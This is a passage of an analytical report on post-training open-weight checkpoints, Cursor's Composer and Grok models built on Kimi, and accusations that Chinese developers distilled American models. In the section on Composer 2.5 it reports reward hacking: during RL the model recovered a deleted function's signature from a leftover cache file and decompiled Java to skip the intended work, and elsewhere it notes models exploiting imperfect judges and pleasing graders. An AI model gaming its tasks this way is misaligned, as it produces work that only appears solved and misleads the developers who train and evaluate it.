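In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues at Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group repeated the R1-Zero experiment on two base models. One has a trillion weights, 63 billion of them active for each token, and the other has 104 billion weights, 7.4 billion of them active. The larger model solved 89.1% of the 2024 AIME problems after 3,600 steps of RL, while the smaller one solved 71.7% after 5,200 steps. If the answers are equally long, each step takes about 8.5 times as much compute on the larger model, so its RL run used roughly six times as much in total. The comparison therefore shows the combined advantage of a larger base model and more RL compute.

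Tang and colleagues also trained the smaller base on solutions written by an RL-trained expert model, and tested their models on newer competitions:

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 104 billion weights, RL | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| 104 billion weights, distillation | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| 1 trillion weights, first stage of RL | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| 1 trillion weights, two stages of RL with self-distillation between them | 92.5% | 78.1% |
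| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 96.7% |

Self-distillation here meant training the original base on the shortest correct solutions from the first stage, which made the model's reasoning more concise and the next round of RL more stable. The trillion-weight model came within six points of GPT-5.5 on AIME without any human-written solutions, but trailed it by almost 19 points on HMMT, a harder competition.

Distillation beat RL for the smaller base, as it had for DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that RL beat distillation for almost all the models they tested, though they used a far weaker teacher.

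Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If RL adds abilities, that count should rise. In the chess experiments, a model's chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose steadily with RL, but the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. When Tang and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing.

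Cursor saw both measures rise throughout Composer 2's RL and concluded that RL was widening the range of tasks the model could solve. How well the results support that conclusion depends on how many attempts the model gets. If RL raises a model's chance of success from 1% to 10% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%, even though it could already solve the problem before RL. Cursor had also continued pretraining the model first, which may have given it more latent ability for RL to bring out.

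Tang and colleagues think pretraining sets an upper limit, because RL cannot supply a mathematical concept or technique that the pretraining data left out. Their results and the chess results fit that view, at least for RL with a simple right-or-wrong score. Someone adapting a checkpoint can raise the limit with continued pretraining, but otherwise the limit depends on the company that publishes the checkpoint.

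### Very small datasets

Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, suggested that adaptation might need very little data. Each fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, s1 on 1,000 worked solutions and LIMO on 817, and each resulting model solved more than half of the AIME problems. DeepSeek got a similar result while developing R1. Training V3's base model on a few thousand solutions raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and the first round of RL after that raised it to 74.0%.

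Such a small dataset can't teach a model much mathematics. The base model probably already knew the mathematics, and the examples taught it to work at length and check its steps. Alibaba's pretraining data is known to have improved the mathematics of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which is why Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used a Llama model to measure what RL alone adds. Choosing examples well also reduces how many are needed. Tang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on 100,000 of their own model's solutions, and it scored 78.4% on AIME, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's student model, which was trained on 800,000 examples.

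All of these results concern mathematics, which is covered widely in textbooks and on websites. A company whose field hardly appears in the pretraining data has little reason to expect similar results from a thousand examples.

### Training a small add-on

Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights takes a lot of hardware, because the chips have to hold several extra numbers for every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

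W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two long, thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more chips than running it. For an N × N matrix and a rank of R, LoRA also cuts the multiplications in each pass from 3N² to 2N² + 6NR, or to about two thirds as many when R is small.

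In 2025 Thinking Machines tested whether LoRA produces models as good as those from full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best settings in each case. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized SFT datasets that post-training normally uses, and in RL on mathematics problems it did so even at rank 1. It did worse when the dataset exceeded the add-on's capacity, and when it was applied only to the attention layers. The company began selling a fine-tuning service soon afterwards, so it had an interest in the result, but it published the conditions under which LoRA falls short.

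A rough count of information explains the pattern. An RL attempt that ends in a single score provides about one bit, however long it is. Thinking Machines' run on the MATH problems used about 320,000 attempts, which provided about 320,000 bits, while the smallest possible add-on for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided only about 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank add-on could reproduce that result.

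Text contains far more information, up to about one bit per token. A rank-256 LoRA adapter for the same Llama model has 700 million weights and, at an estimated two bits per weight, can store only 1.4 billion bits. A dataset of 10,000 worked solutions with 5,000 tokens each holds at most 50 million bits, which fits easily, but continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens could involve up to 200 billion bits. LoRA therefore makes SFT and RL possible on modest hardware, but a developer teaching a model a new field through continued pretraining still has to train the full model.

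### What specialisation takes away

Training on a narrow set of tasks can weaken a model's other abilities. DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 had small losses of this kind. SFT on a mixture of reasoning and general data raised the score for editing code from 25.6% to 44.8%, but lowered accuracy on short factual questions from 28.2% to 24.9%. The final round of RL raised factual accuracy to 30.1%. When Tang and colleagues trained their model to give short, medium or long answers on request, its long answers became slightly less accurate.

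*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* confirms that models forget less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. It traces most of the remaining forgetting to intruder dimensions, which are strong new patterns that LoRA adds to the weight matrices. When the researchers weakened these patterns after training, the model got much better again at predicting ordinary text and lost little of its new skill. Each further round of fine-tuning should add more of them, so a model updated every month may forget more than one adapted once, unless its developer uses on-policy distillation to restore the lost skills.

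### The growing cost of RL

Unreliable scoring also limits RL. DeepSeek could check mathematics with a program but had no reliable check for tasks such as writing, so it ran only a few hundred steps of RL on those tasks. A model that trains for longer against an imperfect judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Scoring also takes compute when another model does it, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts scoring in the RL budget along with generating attempts and updating the weights.

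The best share of compute to spend on RL rises with the budget. In the chess experiments, it rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. The fitted formula put it at about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical model, that most compute should go to pretraining at every budget. In that model, fine-tuning gets exponentially faster as the base model gets better at the relevant skills.

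These shares limit how much a free checkpoint can save. If a developer training from scratch should spend 5% of its compute on RL, a follower who downloads the base model and does equally good RL needs 20 times less compute. If the best share is 28%, the follower needs only 3.6 times less. The saving in money is smaller still, because RL uses chips less efficiently. If RL runs at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 25%, a 28% compute share would make RL about half the cost of the final run, so the free checkpoint would save about half.

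R1-Zero was far from that point, since its RL took less than 4% as many chip-hours as V3's training. We can't infer the right share for a model with hundreds of billions of weights from chess models this small. But if the share rises in the same way, the very cheap derivatives of 2025 partly reflect how little RL anyone was doing. Matching a leader that spends heavily on RL would then cost a follower far more than R1-Zero cost DeepSeek.

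## Commercial systems built on open checkpoints

Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor launched in March 2026, is an unusually well-documented commercial model built on an open checkpoint. Cursor used far more compute to adapt its base model than DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. Composer 2's published scores suggest how much a company can improve another developer's weights, though the results vary greatly with the test and how it is run.

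### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor started as a code editor that sold access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which also compete with it. To build its own model, it considered Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 as open-weight bases. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the three tests Cursor's engineers used to compare them. One consisted of factual questions about software libraries, taken from occasions when an earlier Composer model needed to look something up. In another, the model had to reproduce a file after dozens of edits. The third measured how well the model predicted Cursor's private code, which none of the bases could have seen in training.

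Kimi answered 83.2% of the factual questions, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, but Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The engineers deliberately ignored the base models' scores on agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a programming task step by step with tools. RL changes those abilities so much that the starting score is a poor predictor of the final one. For the same reason, those scores may be a poor guide to what other developers could build from a newly released checkpoint.

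After continued pretraining on code, Cursor ran RL in conditions close to those of its own product. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual machine with a full set of programming tools, and Cursor's system could start more than 500 of these a second in each cluster. The reward depended mainly on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. At one point the model began leaving long reasoning in code comments, and at another it used almost nothing but the command line, so the team added rewards to discourage such behaviour.

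Cursor's training job used chips in three regions, so it did not need one giant data centre. Fireworks AI ran the model to generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. Each training step changes the model only slightly, so an update to its trillion weights came to a few gigabytes after compression, and the sites could exchange updates through ordinary cloud storage.

A Cursor executive said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot did on Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek, by comparison, turned V3 into R1 for about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. If Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute as V3, which has a similar design and slightly more active weights, Cursor's part would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $20 million at 25% utilisation, or $50 million at the 10% utilisation more typical of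 RL. These estimates are only illustrative, since Cursor used newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic, both of which reduce the cost.

The executive's figure may also overstate Cursor's contribution, since Cursor had a reason to stress its own work while the origin of its model was under discussion. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot welcomed the use of its model and said that Cursor had access through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

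If the figure is right, the free checkpoint saved Cursor a quarter of the compute that went into the finished model, plus whatever Moonshot had spent on experiments. That is much less than the cheap derivative models of 2025 suggested.

### How much of the gap it closed

The technical report gives scores for Kimi, Composer 2 and the leading closed models on three programming tests. CursorBench is Cursor's own test. In SWE-bench Multilingual, models fix real bugs in open-source projects, and in Terminal-Bench they carry out tasks on a command line. Cursor ran many of the rival models in its own harness and, where possible, also listed the developers' published scores.

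| Test and source of the comparison scores | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Best rival | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 (GPT-5.4) | 91% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, all in Cursor's harness | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 (GPT-5.4) | 74% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's score for Kimi | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 (GPT-5.4) | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench, all in Cursor's harness | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 (GPT-5.4) | 75% |
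| Terminal-Bench, developers' own scores for Kimi and the rival | 50.8 | 61.7 | 77.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 41% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored eight points higher in Moonshot's tests than in Cursor's. That difference is almost as large as the improvement from Kimi to Composer 2 in Cursor's harness. Cursor trained Composer 2 in this harness, with the same tools used in the test, but Kimi had not been trained in it. Some of Composer 2's improvement therefore probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools.

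Moonshot's score isn't neutral either, because Moonshot presumably chose a harness that suited Kimi. The score in Cursor's harness is the relevant one for a programmer choosing a model to use in Cursor's editor, but estimating how much programming ability the training added requires a harness that favours neither model. Kimi's score in such a harness would probably fall between its two existing figures. Cursor's team describe Composer 2's performance on this test as similar to its base's, and claim a considerable improvement only on Terminal-Bench.

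When Cursor tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks, and Cursor counted each one as a failure. This lowered the score of GPT-5.4, the best rival, and so made Composer 2 appear to close more of the gap.

CursorBench gives the most favourable result, and Cursor had sensible reasons for creating it. The tasks come from its own engineers' work. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer than SWE-bench's. Public tests also leak into training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one version of SWE-bench after finding that leading models had memorised some of the solutions.

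Cursor wrote CursorBench, runs it, and trained Composer 2 on tasks meant to resemble the same kind of work. Outsiders can't run the test themselves to check the scores. Epoch AI lists CursorBench results, but it takes them from Cursor's public leaderboard, so its listing adds no independent evidence.

By July 2026, less than four months after Composer 2's launch, Cursor had added tasks on understanding code, finding bugs, planning and reviewing to its benchmark, and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 was available. On the new version, CursorBench 3.1, Cursor reports 31.9% for Kimi K2.5, 52.2% for Composer 2 and 72.9% for Fable 5 at its highest setting. Composer 2 therefore closed 50% of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and Fable 5, down from the earlier 91%.

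Moonshot had also caught up with Composer 2. Its newer programming model, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 52.7% on the same test. Composer 2 was still cheaper for customers, at $0.56 per task against Kimi's $1.92, but Cursor had lost the lead in accuracy it had paid for. A company that adapts another developer's model therefore has to keep spending to stay ahead of that developer's newer releases.

### A second model from the same checkpoint

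Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. It scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, 11 points above Composer 2, which closed 76% of the gap between Composer 2 and Fable 5. GPT-5.5's best score was about a point higher, at 64.3%. Composer 2.5 cost $0.55 per task, compared with $4.37 for GPT-5.5 and $18.02 for Fable 5. These are customers' costs at list prices, and Cursor sets Composer's price. The faster version of Composer 2.5, which is the default, costs six times as much per token as the standard one.

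According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, much of the change from Composer 2 was in the training tasks. During RL the model learned to solve most of its training problems, and it learns nothing from problems it always solves. Cursor therefore created 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and made them harder as training went on. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests then score the result.

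Harder tasks also led the model to find ways around them. In one case it found a leftover cache file, figured out the file's format and recovered the signature of the deleted function. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, and a smaller developer would need similar tools to know whether its model was learning to program or to get around the tasks.

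Cursor also changed how the model learns from its mistakes. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong. Suppose that the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, recovers, and finishes the task. Its score will hardly suffer. Cursor's method handles this in three steps:

1. At the point of the mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint into the text, such as a list of the available tools.
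2. The model, reading the hint, assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid tool.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that step only.

This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher, so Cursor did not need a stronger model to use one of the cheapest training methods available.

### Why Cursor moved to a new base

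In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later put the compute at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models, and the model's size on a par with Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models. Musk's SpaceX had meanwhile agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*.

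If training the base model, Kimi, counts as 1 unit of compute, Cursor's work on Composer 2 took about 3 more, for a total of about 4. A new frontier-size model with ten to twenty times that total would take 40 to 80 units, or 13 to 27 times what Cursor itself used on Composer 2. The ten-to-twenty multiple may refer to Composer 2.5 instead, which would make the ratio larger.

Cursor's move could mean that adaptation had reached its limit. Further training does not add weights to a checkpoint, and Cursor's researchers thought Composer 2 was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. Tang and colleagues also argued from their RL experiments that pretraining limits what RL can bring out. Cursor now wanted a model for law, finance and data science as well as programming, and a base trained further on code was a poor starting point for that.

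The results for Composer 2.5, however, suggest that adaptation was not exhausted. Cursor gained 11 points from a checkpoint it had already adapted once, so RL was still producing gains when it decided to train a larger model. Cursor also said it would keep releasing models of Composer's size, which it would have little reason to do if it thought adaptation was exhausted, although models of the same size need not use the same base.

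Cursor had other reasons too. Agentpedia (2026) describes the partnership that began in April 2026 as a way for Cursor to overcome a compute shortage. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) emphasised access to SpaceX's chips and the chance to offer stronger models that are cheaper to run. Before the partnership, Cursor may well have preferred a larger base model but been unable to pay for one.

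Depending on competitors for models is also risky. The market research firm IDC (2026) notes that OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor reduced Cursor's direct access to OpenAI's models. IDC treats the withdrawal as part of the conflict between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so it looks more like a consequence of the SpaceX deal than a reason for it. Still, a company that can lose a supplier this way has good reason to want a strong model of its own.

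The joint model's training followed the same sequence that Cursor had used on Kimi. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, it started as a newly pretrained model, continued training on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, and then went through RL on difficult tasks. The new base was made inside the group Cursor was joining, and Cursor's experience of adapting Kimi carried over to it. The most plausible explanation for the move is that Cursor wanted a larger and broader base than any it could download, and had found somebody willing to pay for one.

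### How the new models did

SpaceXAI and Cursor released their joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July 2026. Musk called it an "Opus-class" model that was faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It cost four times as much per input token as the standard version of Composer 2.5 and 2.4 times as much per output token.

Cursor could not use its own benchmark, CursorBench, to show how the extra compute had affected the model. According to a footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company had accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of its own code, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor left out the score and said it had removed the data for future models. A private benchmark can still be contaminated if its owner lets it into the training data.

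Results from outside tests were mixed. handyai reported in *Model Drop* that Grok 4.5 scored 53% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, in a third-party harness, while Fable 5 scored 70%. Grok 4.5 trailed Opus 4.8 by four and a half points on another programming test, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 54%, up from 25% for the previous Grok.

Grok 4.6 followed in August and took first place on CursorBench 3.2, scoring 70.8% at $2.81 per task against Fable 5's 70.5% at $17.32, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). On the previous version of the test, Composer 2.5 scored almost ten points below Fable 5, at about a fifth of Grok 4.6's cost per task. The larger base and extra training therefore closed the rest of the gap to Fable 5 on Cursor's own benchmark. However, if Grok 4.6 started from a Grok 4.5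 checkpoint, it may have kept some of the advantage of having seen Cursor's code.

SpaceXAI then trained another base, larger again, for Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with two leading models:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (longer programming tasks) | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work lasting hours) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
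| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Grok 4.7 matched its rivals on one programming test but scored 20 points below Fable 5.1 on another. By training a new base model, Cursor and SpaceXAI had joined the leading group on at least some tasks, but they did not stay at the front of it.

Among later entries on CursorBench 4.0, which lists each model at several effort settings, Grok 4.7 at "extra high" ranks 20th and costs $6.01 per task. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranks three places higher, scoring 47.7% at $0.98 per task. DeepSeek has generally published its weights, so a developer who waits a few months may find a cheap base that already does as well on this test as a costly model trained in-house.

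Cursor's *Composer* page, which carries the product's new name, Grok Build, still presents Composer as the company's most price-efficient coding model. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* had argued that Cursor doesn't need a generalist model as long as it has a fast, cheap one that solves programmers' problems. The current line-up partly supports this, since Cursor sells an adapted specialist alongside a general model that cost many times more to train.

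### Law, finance and a new open base

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has fine-tuned a Kimi model for legal work. On Harvey's own benchmark, shown in the table above, Grok 4.7 scores three times as high as Fable 5.1 and nearly eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 is the best of the three at long programming tasks, so skill at one kind of work is a poor guide to skill at another. The low scores also suggest that specialists have plenty of room to improve on general models. But a high score for Harvey's model on Harvey's benchmark would raise the same doubts as Composer 2's 91%.

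The investment firm Bridgewater has worked with Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker training service. Kimi's developers could not have collected financial firms' years of private analysis or their staff's judgements of which analysis was good. Results are harder to check than in programming, where a test suite gives an answer in minutes. An investment view may take months to prove right or wrong, so a firm has to rely on experts' grades, and a model can learn to please the graders.

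Thinking Machines trained its open-weight model, Inkling, from scratch, using text generated by Kimi as one of many data sources. Inkling therefore depends less on Kimi than Composer 2 does, but developers who build on Inkling still inherit a little of Kimi's influence.

Composer, Harvey's model and Inkling all relied to some extent on Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. American companies that build on Kimi can keep using the weights they already have, but Moonshot tightened its licence with Kimi K3, so it now partly controls the price of their next base model. The legal position of these derivatives depends on the licence and on where the developer is based.

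### Failures and uncounted derivatives

Companies announce the adaptations that worked, not the fine-tuned models that turned out no better than their base models, so a list of commercial successes doesn't show the success rate. Cursor's first Composer model scored 38.0% on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, only slightly above the 36.0% scored by the unadapted Kimi K2.5, which is free to download. Kimi did better on both public tests, whichever of its scores is used for SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor reported this only because two later models had improved on the first.

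The successes are also narrow. All three tests in Cursor's main comparison concern programming, so they don't measure whether Composer 2 kept Kimi's abilities in medicine, history or foreign languages. When Cursor wanted a model for other professions, it trained on a broader mix of data instead of extending Composer. A derivative's near-frontier results in programming are only weak evidence that its developer can build a strong model for other fields.

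Counting derivative models does not correct for missing failures. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, groups uploaded models under the base that each uploader names. The resulting counts give a student's afternoon project the same weight as a commercial model, include versions that are only compressed, and depend on uploaders naming the base correctly. They also leave out models whose weights are private. Cursor sells access to Composer 2 without publishing it, so the counts omit it, even though Cursor says it took three times as much compute as its base.

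## Documents and testimony on the distillation of American models

Cursor and Moonshot both confirmed which model Composer 2 started from. Outsiders know far less about which models were trained on another company's outputs, because developers don't have to disclose this. The evidence that Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs comes from the American companies, US agencies, Chinese research papers and a few people who spoke to reporters. Most of these sources have a stake in the matter. Together they leave little doubt that the practice is widespread, but they disagree about how much it has helped.

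### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a count of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that the company considers fraudulent. The three developers' shares were very unequal:

| Developer | Exchanges | Share | What the developer wanted, according to Anthropic |
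|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | agents and tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three and made the fewest requests. In Interconnects, Lambert guessed that a small team had made them without most of the company knowing, and he expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

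The developers used Claude in several ways. Its answers can serve as worked examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It can also write tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) or grade another model's attempts, and DeepSeek used it for grading. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the newer version, though we can't tell from this how much its own model improved.

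Two other American companies made similar reports that month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to obtain its model's reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

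These companies compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic also supports US limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the limits don't work. Its logs are still the best available evidence of volume, but outsiders cannot check them.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of running such campaigns, as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. According to the agencies, Alibaba wanted better programming and customer-service dialogue, StepFun wanted coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model, and MiniMax wanted reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model. The agencies inferred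 from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

In the advisory, the agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and other models as sources of training data for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the original versions could not have used data from Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, or GPT-5, which came out that August. They could have used data from older models on the list, such as GPT-4o. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1.

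The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would barely change the figure, since 10 billion tokens at $10 per million cost $100,000, but DeepSeek would have avoided the far larger cost of developing the teacher model.

The advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also disputed. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that in July, when US officials were already making accusations about K3, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some stressed the model's technical innovations. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have any effect as a teacher for K3. The agencies may have evidence they haven't published, and Moonshot could have added Fable 5's data late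 in training, when it would have had less influence.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counted exchanges, but training depends on the number of tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The same assumption gives 130 to 325 billion tokens for MiniMax, 34 to 85 billion for Moonshot, and 1.5 to 3.8 billion for DeepSeek.

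Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated R1's fine-tuning data at 6.4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of about 8,000 tokens each. DeepSeek later reported a shorter average length, which lowers the total to 4.3 billion. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude therefore contained roughly 20 to 75 times as many tokens as the data that turned V3 into a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's exchanges contained fewer tokens than that data.

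CNAS makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that the tokens would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three developers. An equal split of Lambert's total would give each developer 8 to 21 times R1's data, or about one order of magnitude more, and the actual split was far from equal.

Lambert's total would be a large amount of data for post-training but a small amount for pretraining. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for SFT, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. Even the upper estimate for MiniMax is only about 4% of the 7.5 trillion tokens on which the company continued pretraining its earlier model, M1. Although tokens from a strong teacher are more useful than ordinary web text, this many could shape a model's behaviour and skills but not replace the general knowledge it gains from pretraining.

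The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length of an exchange. A coding agent usually resends the whole task history to the model at every step, so the same text may be counted many times. The US agencies wrote of billions of tokens across millions of requests, which, taken literally, suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per request. At that length, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would contain only about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's SFT data. The agencies probably used the phrase loosely, since they attribute billions of tokens to Z.ai alone.

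These figures cover only the exchanges that American companies detected and disclosed. Lambert believes that they are a small part of the synthetic data developers generate with models hosted by US companies, and that most of this use is fairly benign, such as cleaning up existing datasets.

### Evidence from China

Chinese researchers have often described the practice openly. In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages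 other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers with little computing power because they can ask an American model a hard question once, keep the answer and train on it repeatedly. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, especially for manufacturing, but do not direct companies to distil American models.

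An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) describes one such project, in which members of a military unit used GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise code almost as well.

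Projects like these are mostly small and concern narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to flagship models such as Kimi K3. They are also out of date. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after it is done, so many of the papers he reviewed concern the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Companies have good reason not to publish anything about their newest models' teacher models.

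Some researchers have looked for traces of distillation in the models themselves. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. Lambert attributes such answers to SFT on another model's text, which teaches the student phrases that recur in its teacher's answers. But a model can also learn these phrases from the web. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the pages it had collected for V3. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that some companies put into their models' text, would be better evidence of origin. Cheung notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claims the government has found American watermarks in many Chinese models. Even a watermark would not show how much the teacher's text improved the student.

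China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

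### The main reason or one of several

The same official said the U.S. government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The US government has not always described the effect so strongly. In an April 2026 memo, the White House's science office wrote that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026), the memo describes these models as comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks, at lower cost. Lambert also thinks that Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks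 makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. If so, the gap has narrowed less than the scores suggest, and there is less narrowing to explain.

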